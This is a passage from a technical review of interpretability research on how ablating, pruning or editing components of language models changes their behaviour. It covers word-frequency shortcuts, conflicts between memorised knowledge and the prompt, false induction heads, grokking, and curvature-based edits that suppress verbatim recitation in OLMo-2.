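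| Model | Probability of target | Probability of noise | Log-loss with α = 0 | Log-loss with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Second feed-forward layer removed | 0.98 | at most 0.02 | 0.02 | at least 1.97 |

Removing the layer nearly triples the model's loss on data like its training data. The layer helped the model predict that kind of data, but the new test doesn't require what the layer contributed.

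The value of α also determines whether removal can raise accuracy. A well-trained model ranks noise first only if noise is more likely than the target, which requires α to be above 0.5. The second and third theorems assume α is below 0.4, where a well-trained model would already rank the target first without any removal. They therefore explain how removal can make a model more confident in the right answer, but not how it can correct a wrong one.

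Similar doubts apply to the Madrid example. When Chen and colleagues let the intact model continue, it wrote "Madrid is located in the north of Spain". The truncated model wrote "Madrid is located in Spain". The intact model's sentence is false, since Madrid is near the centre of the country, but the model still named Spain after writing "the". Truncation made the model name the country sooner, and also happened to remove a false detail.

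Chen and colleagues also report that the intact model predicts "Spain" after the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of". "The" follows "of" very often in English, so a rule based only on the last word should favour "the" here too. That rule evidently doesn't prevail when the rest of the prompt makes a name more likely. The same pattern appears in their GSM8K results, where a few worked examples in the prompt removed the benefit of truncation.

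The example is also weak evidence for a conflict between memory and reasoning, because the factual recall that Chen and colleagues classify as reasoning draws on memory too. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that small transformers can store facts efficiently as associations, but leaves open whether larger models keep particular facts in attention or feed-forward matrices. The name task is a better example of in-context reasoning, since "Mary" appears in the prompt, but the intact model usually gets that task right.

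### Other explanations for the generic word

A late feed-forward layer might raise the probability of "the" simply because the word is common. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer, where a neuron is a single number in the longer vector between a feed-forward layer's input and output matrices. They found some neurons in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. The less certain Pythia-410M's predictions are, the closer they are to these overall frequencies.

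Neurons that lower a model's confidence in this way slightly increase its loss when it is right and prevent large losses when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. Removing their effect would appear to help on questions the model can answer, such as easy questions about capitals, and to hurt on others. Truncating the last layer's input matrix could well disturb these neurons, but nobody has checked whether it does in the Madrid example.

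The two explanations make different predictions. An association between "in" and "the" should raise the probability of "the" after "in" but not after a word like "very", whereas a frequency effect should also raise "of" and "and", and do so after almost any word. The Madrid probabilities are consistent with both explanations, because "the" and "a" are common words that often follow "in". In one case, GPT-J's discarded directions completed "The twin city of Wellington is" with "Of", which fits frequency better because "of" seldom follows "is".

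Even so, a frequency neuron can make common tokens either more or less likely. The one that Stolfo and colleagues examine most closely in Pythia-410M lowers the probability of common tokens and raises that of rare ones, so removing it would make "the" more likely. They infer that without this neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. If that is also true after "Madrid is located in", it would support the idea that "the" gets too much weight.

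Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, studied where models store word pairs. They searched trained models for a small set of weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone when all the other weights are zero. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough. This small network's log-losses correlated at 0.96 with those of a table of word-pair frequencies.

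The largest share of these weights was in the first feed-forward layer, whereas Chen and colleagues truncated the last one to change the Madrid prediction. Deleting the weights that Chang and Bergen identified left the models repeating a single common token, while deleting an equal number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. A language model evidently needs the word pairs it has learned, so a helpful truncation must remove something much narrower.

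The two findings are compatible if the first layer begins to predict "the" and late layers strengthen that prediction. The search by Chang and Bergen looks for a small set of weights that is sufficient, so it could miss the late layers' contribution. It also selected mostly first-layer weights in an untrained model, which suggests that the location partly reflects the structure of transformers or the search method. But the result rules out the simple picture in which attention does the reasoning and the last feed-forward layers hold the word pairs.

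Finally, "the" may begin a correct answer that is worded differently. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that a model must divide its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing. Asked to choose the most populous country in North America from "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 chooses correctly, but if "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it chooses "Canada". In the same way, "Spain" has to share probability with "the centre of Spain" and "the Iberian Peninsula".

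Their remedy leaves the weights alone. It divides the probability of each answer after the full question by its probability after a short, neutral prompt:

score = P(answer | full question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

For the Madrid example, the neutral prompt could be "is located in". Suppose it gives "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.005. Using the intact Pythia's probabilities, "the" would score 1.0 and "Spain" about 16, because mentioning Madrid makes "Spain" much more likely and leaves "the" unchanged. (The neutral probabilities are invented.)

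On a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights, this correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 44.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 53.7% to 72.3% on judging whether film reviews were positive, but lowered it from 50.4% to 44.7% on ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues show that a model can contain the information it needs and still answer wrongly because of a general preference for certain words. This supports the broad idea that something can drown out an answer, but gives no reason to think that a faulty component is the cause.

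### How to show that an association is a shortcut

In Geirhos and colleagues' sense of the term, an association that gives "the" the right probability in ordinary text is a shortcut only if it fails under harder conditions. The evidence therefore has to come from cases where the usual pattern doesn't hold.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created such cases by planting actors' names in film reviews. The names were known to affect whether a model classified a review as positive or negative, although a name alone should not decide that. The researchers traced the effect to particular attention heads, which pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the effect. This is a clearer demonstration than the Madrid example because the researchers controlled the misleading clue and knew the correct answer.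 It also shows that shortcuts can involve attention heads, so the division between attention and feed-forward layers in the artificial task is not a general rule.

A similar test for "the" could use places whose country's name begins with "the". "Amsterdam is located in" should continue with "the" even if the model names the country immediately, because the answer is "the Netherlands". If truncation lowers the probability of "the" as much for Amsterdam as for Madrid, it has replaced a bias towards "the" with a bias against it. If truncation improves the prediction for Madrid without changing the one for Amsterdam, the removed directions were probably interfering with the choice of answer.

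Researchers could also count how often "the" follows phrases like "Madrid is located in" in the Pile, the public text on which Pythia was trained. If it comes next about half the time, Pythia's probability of 0.499 is accurate, and truncation makes the model worse at predicting such text. If the share is closer to a tenth, Pythia gives "the" too high a probability even for its own training data, and the shortcut explanation becomes much stronger.

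Testing whether word pairs specifically cause the error would require changing the training data. One could train two copies of a small model, one on ordinary text and the other on text where "in the" is much rarer but "the" is equally common overall. If the association causes the error, truncating a late feed-forward layer should help the first copy much more than the second on prompts that end in "in". If the layer merely favours common words, truncation should help both about equally.

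## Can removing heads shift a model between its memory and its prompt?

Both continuations of the Madrid prompt came from training, but a prompt can also contradict what a model has learned, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Given "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", a model can answer "Paris" from parametric memory or copy "Rome" from the prompt. Memory is the better source when the prompt contains a false document, but not when the facts have changed since training and the prompt has the new ones. An ablation that moves a model from one source to the other can raise or lower its score, depending on which answer the test counts as correct.

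### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) took countries whose capitals a model could already name and put a false capital in the prompt. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, late attention layers brought the answer to the final position. Some heads in these layers mainly carried the remembered capital ("memory heads"), and others mainly carried the capital in the prompt ("context heads").

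To measure one head at a time, they used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record every head's output.
2. Replace "Rome" with a marker for an unknown word, run the model again and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed to its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.

The head's score is the change in the model's preference for "Rome":

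score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in step 1 − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in step 3

A head with a negative score normally makes the model less likely to follow the prompt, so zeroing the heads with the most negative scores should make the model follow the prompt more often. A second score, from prompts that hide "France", identifies the heads that make the model less likely to rely on memory. Jin, Cao and colleagues tried several pruning rates on 200 development questions and found that removing 5% of the heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

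The table compares pruning to telling the model to use one source and ignore the other. It gives the percentage of answers that came from the intended source.

| Model | Memory: intact | Memory: instructed | Memory: pruned | Prompt: intact | Prompt: instructed | Prompt: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 12.5 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 87.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 29.8 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 99.3 |
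| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 36.0 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.6 | 0.4 | 86.3 | 39.4 | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| Average of eight models | 49.7 | 20.8 | 93.7 | 50.3 | 85.3 | 88.8 |

Pruning shifted the models by 44.0 points towards memory and 38.5 towards the prompt. Telling the models to use the prompt worked almost as well as pruning, but telling them to ignore it made them rely on it more. Most of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and newer ones respond differently. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, a question and a document containing a false statement. They followed the statement nearly every time when told to use only the document, but 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

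Pruning the heads that Jin, Cao and colleagues identified using questions about capitals also worked for other facts, but less reliably. It raised GPT-J's use of memory from 41.5% to 63.3% for official languages, but only from 54.0% to 58.9% for the countries that cities belong to. In OPT-1.3B, pruning meant to increase use of the prompt instead reduced it from 80.8% to 44.1% on questions about continents. More than half of the answers then matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory, so the pruning had damaged something else.

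A more practical test used 1,000 questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. Pruning 3% of the heads raised accuracy from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B. The average gain is 4.8 points. Jin, Cao and colleagues report 6.2, but that figure includes an added instruction, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points by itself.

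### Heads whose effect reverses

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested whether "memory heads" and "context heads" have fixed jobs, as their names suggest, in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The prompts contradicted the model's memory with either a single false sentence, like the one about Rome, or a paragraph of coherent, persuasive evidence for the false answer.

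They found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after a single sentence, then removed the same heads after a paragraph. The table gives the change in that probability.

| Head removed | After one false sentence | After a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
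| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. Li, Chen and Tong call all four "context heads", but heads whose removal favours the prompt would be memory heads in the earlier terminology. They also removed the attention part of each of Gemma's 26 layers. Only six of these removals favoured the remembered answer in both kinds of conflict and when there was no conflict. They conclude that influential heads carry information from both memory and the prompt, and that the rest of the input determines which dominates.

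Removing several heads together did not combine the benefits of removing each one alone. When the prompt contained a false paragraph, the intact model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. The best single removal raised this to 0.12, and the best three together raised it to 0.24. The best ten together raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped on its own.

Removing an early head may change a later head's behavior so that there is no longer a reason to remove the later one. Path patching cannot detect this because it holds all the other heads fixed while it scores one, whereas pruning lets the outputs of the remaining heads change.

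Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models from four families and found that just rewording the question, a smaller change than adding a paragraph of false evidence, could shift the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. The abstract gives the maximum as 80. The largest difference was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". That 95-point difference is more than twice the average shift that Jin, Cao and colleagues got by pruning.

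Irrelevant text can greatly change how much a model relies on its prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues put roughly 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's use of the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. The same passage reduced it in some Qwen3 and Ministral models. A head's measured role may therefore depend heavily on the template used to find it. Jeripity Venkata describes memory and context heads as having dominant rather than exclusive functions, which fits these results better than a fixed division does.

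### Running the model twice

Li, Chen and Tong developed a method called JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to deal with both problems. To find heads that help consistently, it first scales each head's output up or down on four examples that cover the different kinds of conflict, and measures the effect on the desired answer. It then discards heads that do harm in any type of conflict and keeps the best few, such as five.

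The model then processes each question twice. The first run is undisturbed and saves the chosen heads' outputs. The second run adds a multiple of each saved output to whatever the head now produces:

new output = output in the second run + α × output saved from the first run

A negative α works against the head's original contribution, and a positive α strengthens it. Li, Chen and Tong choose the values of α using validation questions.

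Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late head adds 2 to the logit difference ("Rome" minus "Paris") in the first run. In the second run, a change to an earlier head makes the late head add −1 instead, so it now favours "Paris". Zeroing the late head would bring its contribution to 0 and remove that support for "Paris". With α = −1, JuICE instead subtracts the first run's 2 from −1, which gives −3.

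Li, Chen and Tong prove that the same thing can happen in a simplified two-layer model that has learned both to recall facts and to copy from the prompt. The second layer's only head does both jobs. Removing the first layer's head stops the copying, but the second layer's head can still recall the fact. A method that had classified both heads as context heads would remove the second one too.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six kinds of facts, including capitals, authors and company founders. Only the true answer counts as correct, and the prompt contradicts it in every column except "no conflict". "One run" is a version of JuICE without the second run.

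| Model and method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, intact | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, heads pruned | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma, two runs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2, intact | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2, heads pruned | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2, one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2, two runs | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

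With two runs, both models answered almost as well after a false paragraph as they did without one. Pruning by the method of Jin, Cao and colleagues worked equally well on Llama 2 when the conflict was a single sentence, but not when it was a paragraph. Pruning also lowered Gemma's accuracy without any conflict by 17 points. On book authors, that accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3%.

JuICE can also shift a model toward its prompt. On five tests where the prompt's answer counts as correct, it raised Gemma's average from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for pruning. JuICE amplifies some heads and adjusts the strength of the change, so it is not strictly an ablation. Its results show that changing a few heads can control whether a model uses its memory or its prompt, but they don't show that those heads were harmful or had only one function.

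### How attention can suppress recall

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) found that the competition between memory and prompt can start before the late attention heads discussed so far, and can involve feed-forward layers. The study used models that accept both images and text. In one example, a written statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo is followed by a question that either names the tower or shows a picture of it.

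The models usually relied more on memory when a subject was shown in a picture than when it was named in text. Gemma 3 12B answered with the country from its memory for 2.2% of buildings named in text and 83.0% of buildings shown in images. The gap varied widely between models and types of question, and was small or reversed in the larger Gemma 3 27B.

Paraselli and colleagues disabled the feed-forward layers five at a time, only at the positions of the name or image. This moved the models towards the prompt's answer for images but had much less effect for names. These layers might contribute little to recall for named buildings, or attention to the false statement might be suppressing their contribution.

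To decide between these explanations, they blocked attention from the building's name to the false statement, and the models shifted strongly towards memory. When they repeated the experiment with the feed-forward outputs held at their values from a normal run, most of the shift disappeared. Attention to the statement had therefore influenced the models' predictions largely by changing what the feed-forward layers added.

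Blocking attention had only a small effect with images. The models seem to need more layers to identify what a picture shows than to identify a name, and by then the early feed-forward layers have contributed the remembered fact. When Paraselli and colleagues copied an image's representation from a late layer back into the first one, the share of remembered answers fell to nearly the level for names.

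This is a problem for locating memory by ablation. Tests on prompts that name a building and include a conflicting statement would wrongly suggest that these feed-forward layers hardly matter for recall, because attention had already suppressed what they normally do.

### Copying false examples

If the prompt is wrong, the components that use it cause the errors. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples with systematically wrong labels. In a simple version of the task, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". The models then had to classify a new item, and only its true category counted as correct.

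The scores are adjusted for any constant preference for one label, so a change in that preference cannot explain the results. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 sets of texts with different parts of the layers after the 16th set to zero.

| Part removed | Examples with false labels | Examples with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| All late layers | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Late attention heads only | 47.6 | 64.5 |
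| Late feed-forward layers only | 38.0 | 65.8 |

Removing the late attention heads recovered 10 of the 28 points lost to the false labels. The effect was much weaker in two other models, with a gain of 4.1 points in GPT-2 XL and a loss of 0.8 in GPT-NeoX. The harmful parts here are attention heads, whereas in the Madrid example Chen and colleagues blamed a feed-forward layer for a word association.

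Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. Using only the simple task with vegetables, sports and animals, they scored each head by how strongly it attended to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new item. Zeroing GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap between false and correct examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 other datasets. Removing five random heads had little effect. They call the five high-scoring heads "false induction heads" because these heads copy labels much as an induction head copies a token.

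This is stronger evidence than most beneficial ablations provide. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads by what they attended to on a separate task, so the gain cannot come from trying many ablations and keeping the one with the best accuracy. They also checked the heads' outputs directly and found that, on the simple task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For sets of random heads, the average difference was close to zero.

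Removing the heads also lowered accuracy when the examples were correct, by 1.3 points on average and by 9.2 on one dataset. A small part of the reduction in the gap comes from this drop. The heads are harmful only if the labels are mistakes, since a user who deliberately gives familiar categories new names would want the model to copy those names.

### Pruning and reliance on the prompt

Pruning for compression removes far more of a network, usually without targeting memory or use of the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that it harms memory before it harms use of the prompt. They used SparseGPT, which deletes individual weights and adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's output close to the original. The table shows how many weights they could remove from four models with 13 to 33 billion weights before average accuracy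 fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a supporting document | Memory or prompt | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with a supporting document | Memory or prompt | 60% |
| DisentQA, with a document that contradicts memory | Prompt | 70% |
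| Infer a linear rule from 32 examples | Prompt | 60% |
| Infer a decision tree from 32 examples | Prompt | 70% |

Pruning sometimes improved the use of documents. It raised OPT-30B's accuracy by 9.7% when the document contradicted the model's memory, as one would expect if a weaker memory competes less with the prompt. Among unpruned OPT models trained on the same amount of text, factual recall also declined sooner than the ability to use a document as model size decreased. Jin, Clement and colleagues suggest that storing more facts takes more weights, while a fairly small set of weights is enough to learn from examples in many different tasks.

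They also pruned attention and feed-forward layers separately in LLaMA-13B. The two were about equally important for learning a rule from examples, but removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced factual recall by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. This is evidence that the two types of layer have partly different roles, but not that facts and reasoning are separated within a single weight matrix.

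Summarisation offers a more natural test, because a good summary should contain only what is in the document. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues removed half the weights of models including Llama 2 and Mistral. They tested the models on news, legal texts and medical research, with three differently worded prompts for each document. The pruned models produced fewer hallucinations (statements that the document does not support), and their summaries shared more words with the source. Within the range tested, removing more weights reduced the risk of hallucination further.

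The models did not improve overall. After pruning with SparseGPT, Llama 2 7B's perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 6.5 to 7.9, and its summaries of one set of news articles overlapped less with those written by people. A model can avoid unsupported statements simply by copying more of the document, so the result is better evidence that the models relied more on the prompt than that they understood it better.

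Later work only partly supports the idea that the ability to use a prompt survives pruning. *Efficient Reasoning Models*, a 2025 survey, cites findings that pruning significantly degrades reasoning and that performance can collapse after a moderate share of the weights is removed. Learning a simple rule from 32 examples is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model can sustain a long calculation.

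In a sharper disagreement, *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) reports that removing only about 1% of the channels in the feed-forward layers reduced scores on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a supplied passage, by 17.8 to 64.5 points in three model families. Removing a channel, or neuron, deletes a whole group of weights, while SparseGPT can choose weights one by one and compensate for their loss, which may explain much of the difference. The SQuAD score also depends on how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a model that started giving longer answers would lose points even if it still found the right passage.

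Storing a model's weights at lower precision removes none of them and usually harms factual recall only slightly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models in *Through a Compressed Lens*. Recall generally declined, more so in the smaller Qwen model, but occasionally improved. They suggest that the added noise may sometimes help recall by accident. If so, a small gain after compression doesn't necessarily mean that compression removed a competing source of answers.

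## Are memorised text, facts and reasoning held in separate weights?

Pruning a language model tends to damage its recall of facts before its ability to use a document in the prompt, so the two abilities may depend on partly different weights. To test this, researchers can remove one set of weights and check whether this damages one ability but not the other. That result alone is ambiguous, because the damaged ability may be easier to damage in general. The evidence is much stronger if removing a second set of weights damages the other ability but not the first. The two sets can be in the same layer, and may even be different directions in the same matrix.

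### Addition on a clock

The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon added every training pair correctly but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

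Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the network had learned. It turns the two numbers, a and b, into angles and adds them. The logit of each possible answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

each with a different whole number k. All five cosines equal 1 when c is correct. For other values of c they fall out of step and largely cancel.

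Only 10 directions in the 512-neuron feed-forward layer carry these terms to the output. Keeping those 10 and removing the rest halved the test loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the 10 raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. In another test, Nanda and colleagues removed everything but the five frequencies from the logits, without changing the network itself, and the loss fell by 70%.

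Whatever lay outside the algorithm was therefore slightly harmful. But the intact network already gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998, so there were practically no mistakes left to correct. Removing it earlier in training would probably have helped more. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the loss calculated from the five frequencies alone began to fall, but the ordinary test loss stayed high because the network's memorised answers masked the effect of its partly formed algorithm.

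Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, tested whether memorised answers and the ability to solve new questions could each be removed without the other. They replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. A two-layer network without attention learned these answers and still solved nearly all new questions. The neurons that carry out the algorithm for solving new questions have weights that follow a regular wave, so they ranked neurons by how wave-like their weights were. Deleting the least wave-like neurons first reduced recall of the random answers but left accuracy on new questions high. Deleting the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect.

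This separation is almost as clean as it could be, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the task has a single rule and the random answers are unrelated to it.

### Ranking directions by curvature

Nobody understands a large language model in this much detail, so researchers need a way of sorting its weights that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sort them by how sensitive the loss is to each direction. If the loss is at a minimum and someone shifts the weights a small distance h along some direction, the loss rises by about

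½ × curvature × h²

A direction is sharp if its curvature is high and flat if its curvature is low. Earlier research found that individual memorised examples have sharp directions. If a model has learned one exact item, a small change to the relevant weights can make it fail on that item.

Averaging over many examples reverses this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction has a curvature of 2 for each of 1,000 examples, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised example and zero for the rest. The second direction is 50 times as sharp as the first for the memorised example, but its average curvature over all 1,000 examples is only 0.1, a twentieth of the first direction's.

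Measuring curvature exactly is impractical for a large model. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, and a table of how each pair of them jointly affects the loss would have a trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces that table with two much smaller ones of a million entries each. Table A describes the matrix's typical inputs, and table G describes how sensitive the loss is to its outputs. The edit has four steps:

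1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model to calculate A and G for a weight matrix W.
2. Find the main directions vⱼ of A, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of G, with strengths λᵢ.
3. Write W as a sum of pieces Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and estimate the curvature of each piece as λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and set the rest to zero.

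LASER ranks the pieces of a matrix by singular value, which depends only on the matrix. The curvature ranking also depends on the text run through the model. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's explainer of the research Merullo and colleagues did there, associates low curvature with memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns". The ranking therefore measures how widely the model uses a direction, and a direction with low curvature does not necessarily store memorised content.

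### Random labels in an image model

Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights to classify photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. They then edited the feed-forward parts of the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature. The table compares this with truncating the same layers by singular value. All figures are percentages.

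| Version of the model | Random labels recalled | Correct label given for those images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Truncated by singular value | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| Edited by curvature | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

The edited model classified the mislabelled images almost as well as new ones, although its training data had never included their correct labels. It had evidently learned to recognise these images, but the memorised labels had overridden that ability. A model trained without random labels scored 77.2% on new images, so the edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

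This is one of the most convincing beneficial ablations, because Merullo and colleagues introduced the harmful associations themselves and the answers changed as expected if the edit removed them. They do not mention using separate images to choose the layers, but ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so picking the best of a few dozen edits could not produce a gain of 4.7 points by luck.

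In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in small models, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They added 500 randomly labelled images of random noise to the training set of an image classifier. Keeping only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer left accuracy on real images close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, no cutoff separated accuracy on real images from accuracy on noise images.

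With 10% of the labels wrong, Bernstein and colleagues got a better separation when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. That limits the method's practical use, because someone who knew which labels were wrong could leave those images out of training.

The effect also occurs without wrong labels. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. It first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at them as it memorised the limited set of rules in its training data. Removing the flat directions from its second feed-forward layer made it worse at memorised rules but recovered about half of the performance it had lost on new ones. The same cut in the attention part of that layer only harmed performance.

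### Recited text in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues next edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. They collected passages that the model had memorised, gave it the first 64 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The model has 32 layers, and they edited two feed-forward input matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They chose these settings using half of the passages and tested the edited model on the other half.

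Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on other tasks.

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (the answer is in the prompt) | 93–99% |
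| Closed-book questions (the answer must come from memory) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recitation is a much stricter test than the others. If each token's chance of being right fell to 93%, independently of the other tokens, the model would complete only about 3% of the 48-token passages without a mistake. Counting only exact matches therefore exaggerates how much more the edit affects recitation than facts. However, the edited model usually missed far more than a word or two, and only 8.8% of its continuations matched at least three-quarters of the original.

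The contrast between open-book and closed-book questions is easier to interpret because one test, TriviaQA, comes in both forms. The edited model's score fell 13 points when it had to answer from memory (78.0% to 64.8%) but only 4 when the prompt included the relevant encyclopedia page (76.0% to 72.0%). This supports a partial separation between recalling facts from the weights and using information in the prompt, here within feed-forward matrices rather than between memory heads and context heads.

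The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 17%, compared with about 4% for LASER's change to GPT-J. General damage is unlikely to explain the losses on facts and mathematics, judging by a comparison with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns to switch off individual weights so that a model fails on a list of memorised passages. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but the model still scored 76.6% on TriviaQA without the encyclopedia page. On the GSM8K maths problems it scored 61.0%, compared with 44.7% after the curvature edit and 67.5% before it.

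"Separate" is still too strong a word, because memorised text and other text evidently both use the flat and sharp directions, to different degrees. In layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded about 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Recitation would almost certainly not survive the reverse test, removing the sharp directions, because nearly everything the model does depends on them.

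Suppressing recitation does not erase the memory. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the starting point of the prompts, the edited model's average exact match with the original text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed memories completely. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) suggests that a small set of components may trigger recitation while the text is stored throughout the model. If so, an edit could disable the trigger but leave much of the text in place.

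### Why arithmetic suffers along with facts

Logic survived the edit, but performance fell more on mathematics than on closed-book questions, which suggests that weights do not divide neatly into memory and reasoning. On a GSM8K problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model repeats the intact model's solution word for word up to the final sum. It correctly finds 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but adds them up to 220 instead of 260.

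On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, accuracy fell by 22.8 points on counting objects and 17.6 on multi-step arithmetic, but by only one point on average across the other 25 tasks.

The evidence that the edit improves logic is much weaker. Only five of the 27 tasks improved. The largest gain, from 76.4% to 81.2% on evaluating Boolean expressions, is 12 of 250 questions, and the best of 27 results tends to look good by chance. In the only example Merullo and colleagues print of a solution corrected by the edit, both the edited and intact models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as True. The edited model still reaches the right answer because it copies the next word, "and", correctly, while the intact model changes it to "or".

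Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the arithmetic errors. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. The modular addition network makes the second explanation plausible, because its algorithm is general but uses only 10 directions. If a language model had a similar mechanism, those directions would look flat on ordinary text, where sums are rare. An edit based on curvature measured on such text therefore cannot separate a rarely used algorithm from a memorised table.

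Measuring curvature on text full of arithmetic might settle whether arithmetic and memorised passages depend on different directions in the weights. They would if the model kept its arithmetic after the removal but still lost its memorised passages.

The same problem could affect methods that use flat directions for other purposes. *CurvDelta* (2026) limits further training to low-curvature directions so that a model can learn or forget something without losing its other abilities. If the text used to measure curvature contains few sums or rare facts, the new training could overwrite the model's ability to do arithmetic or recall such facts.

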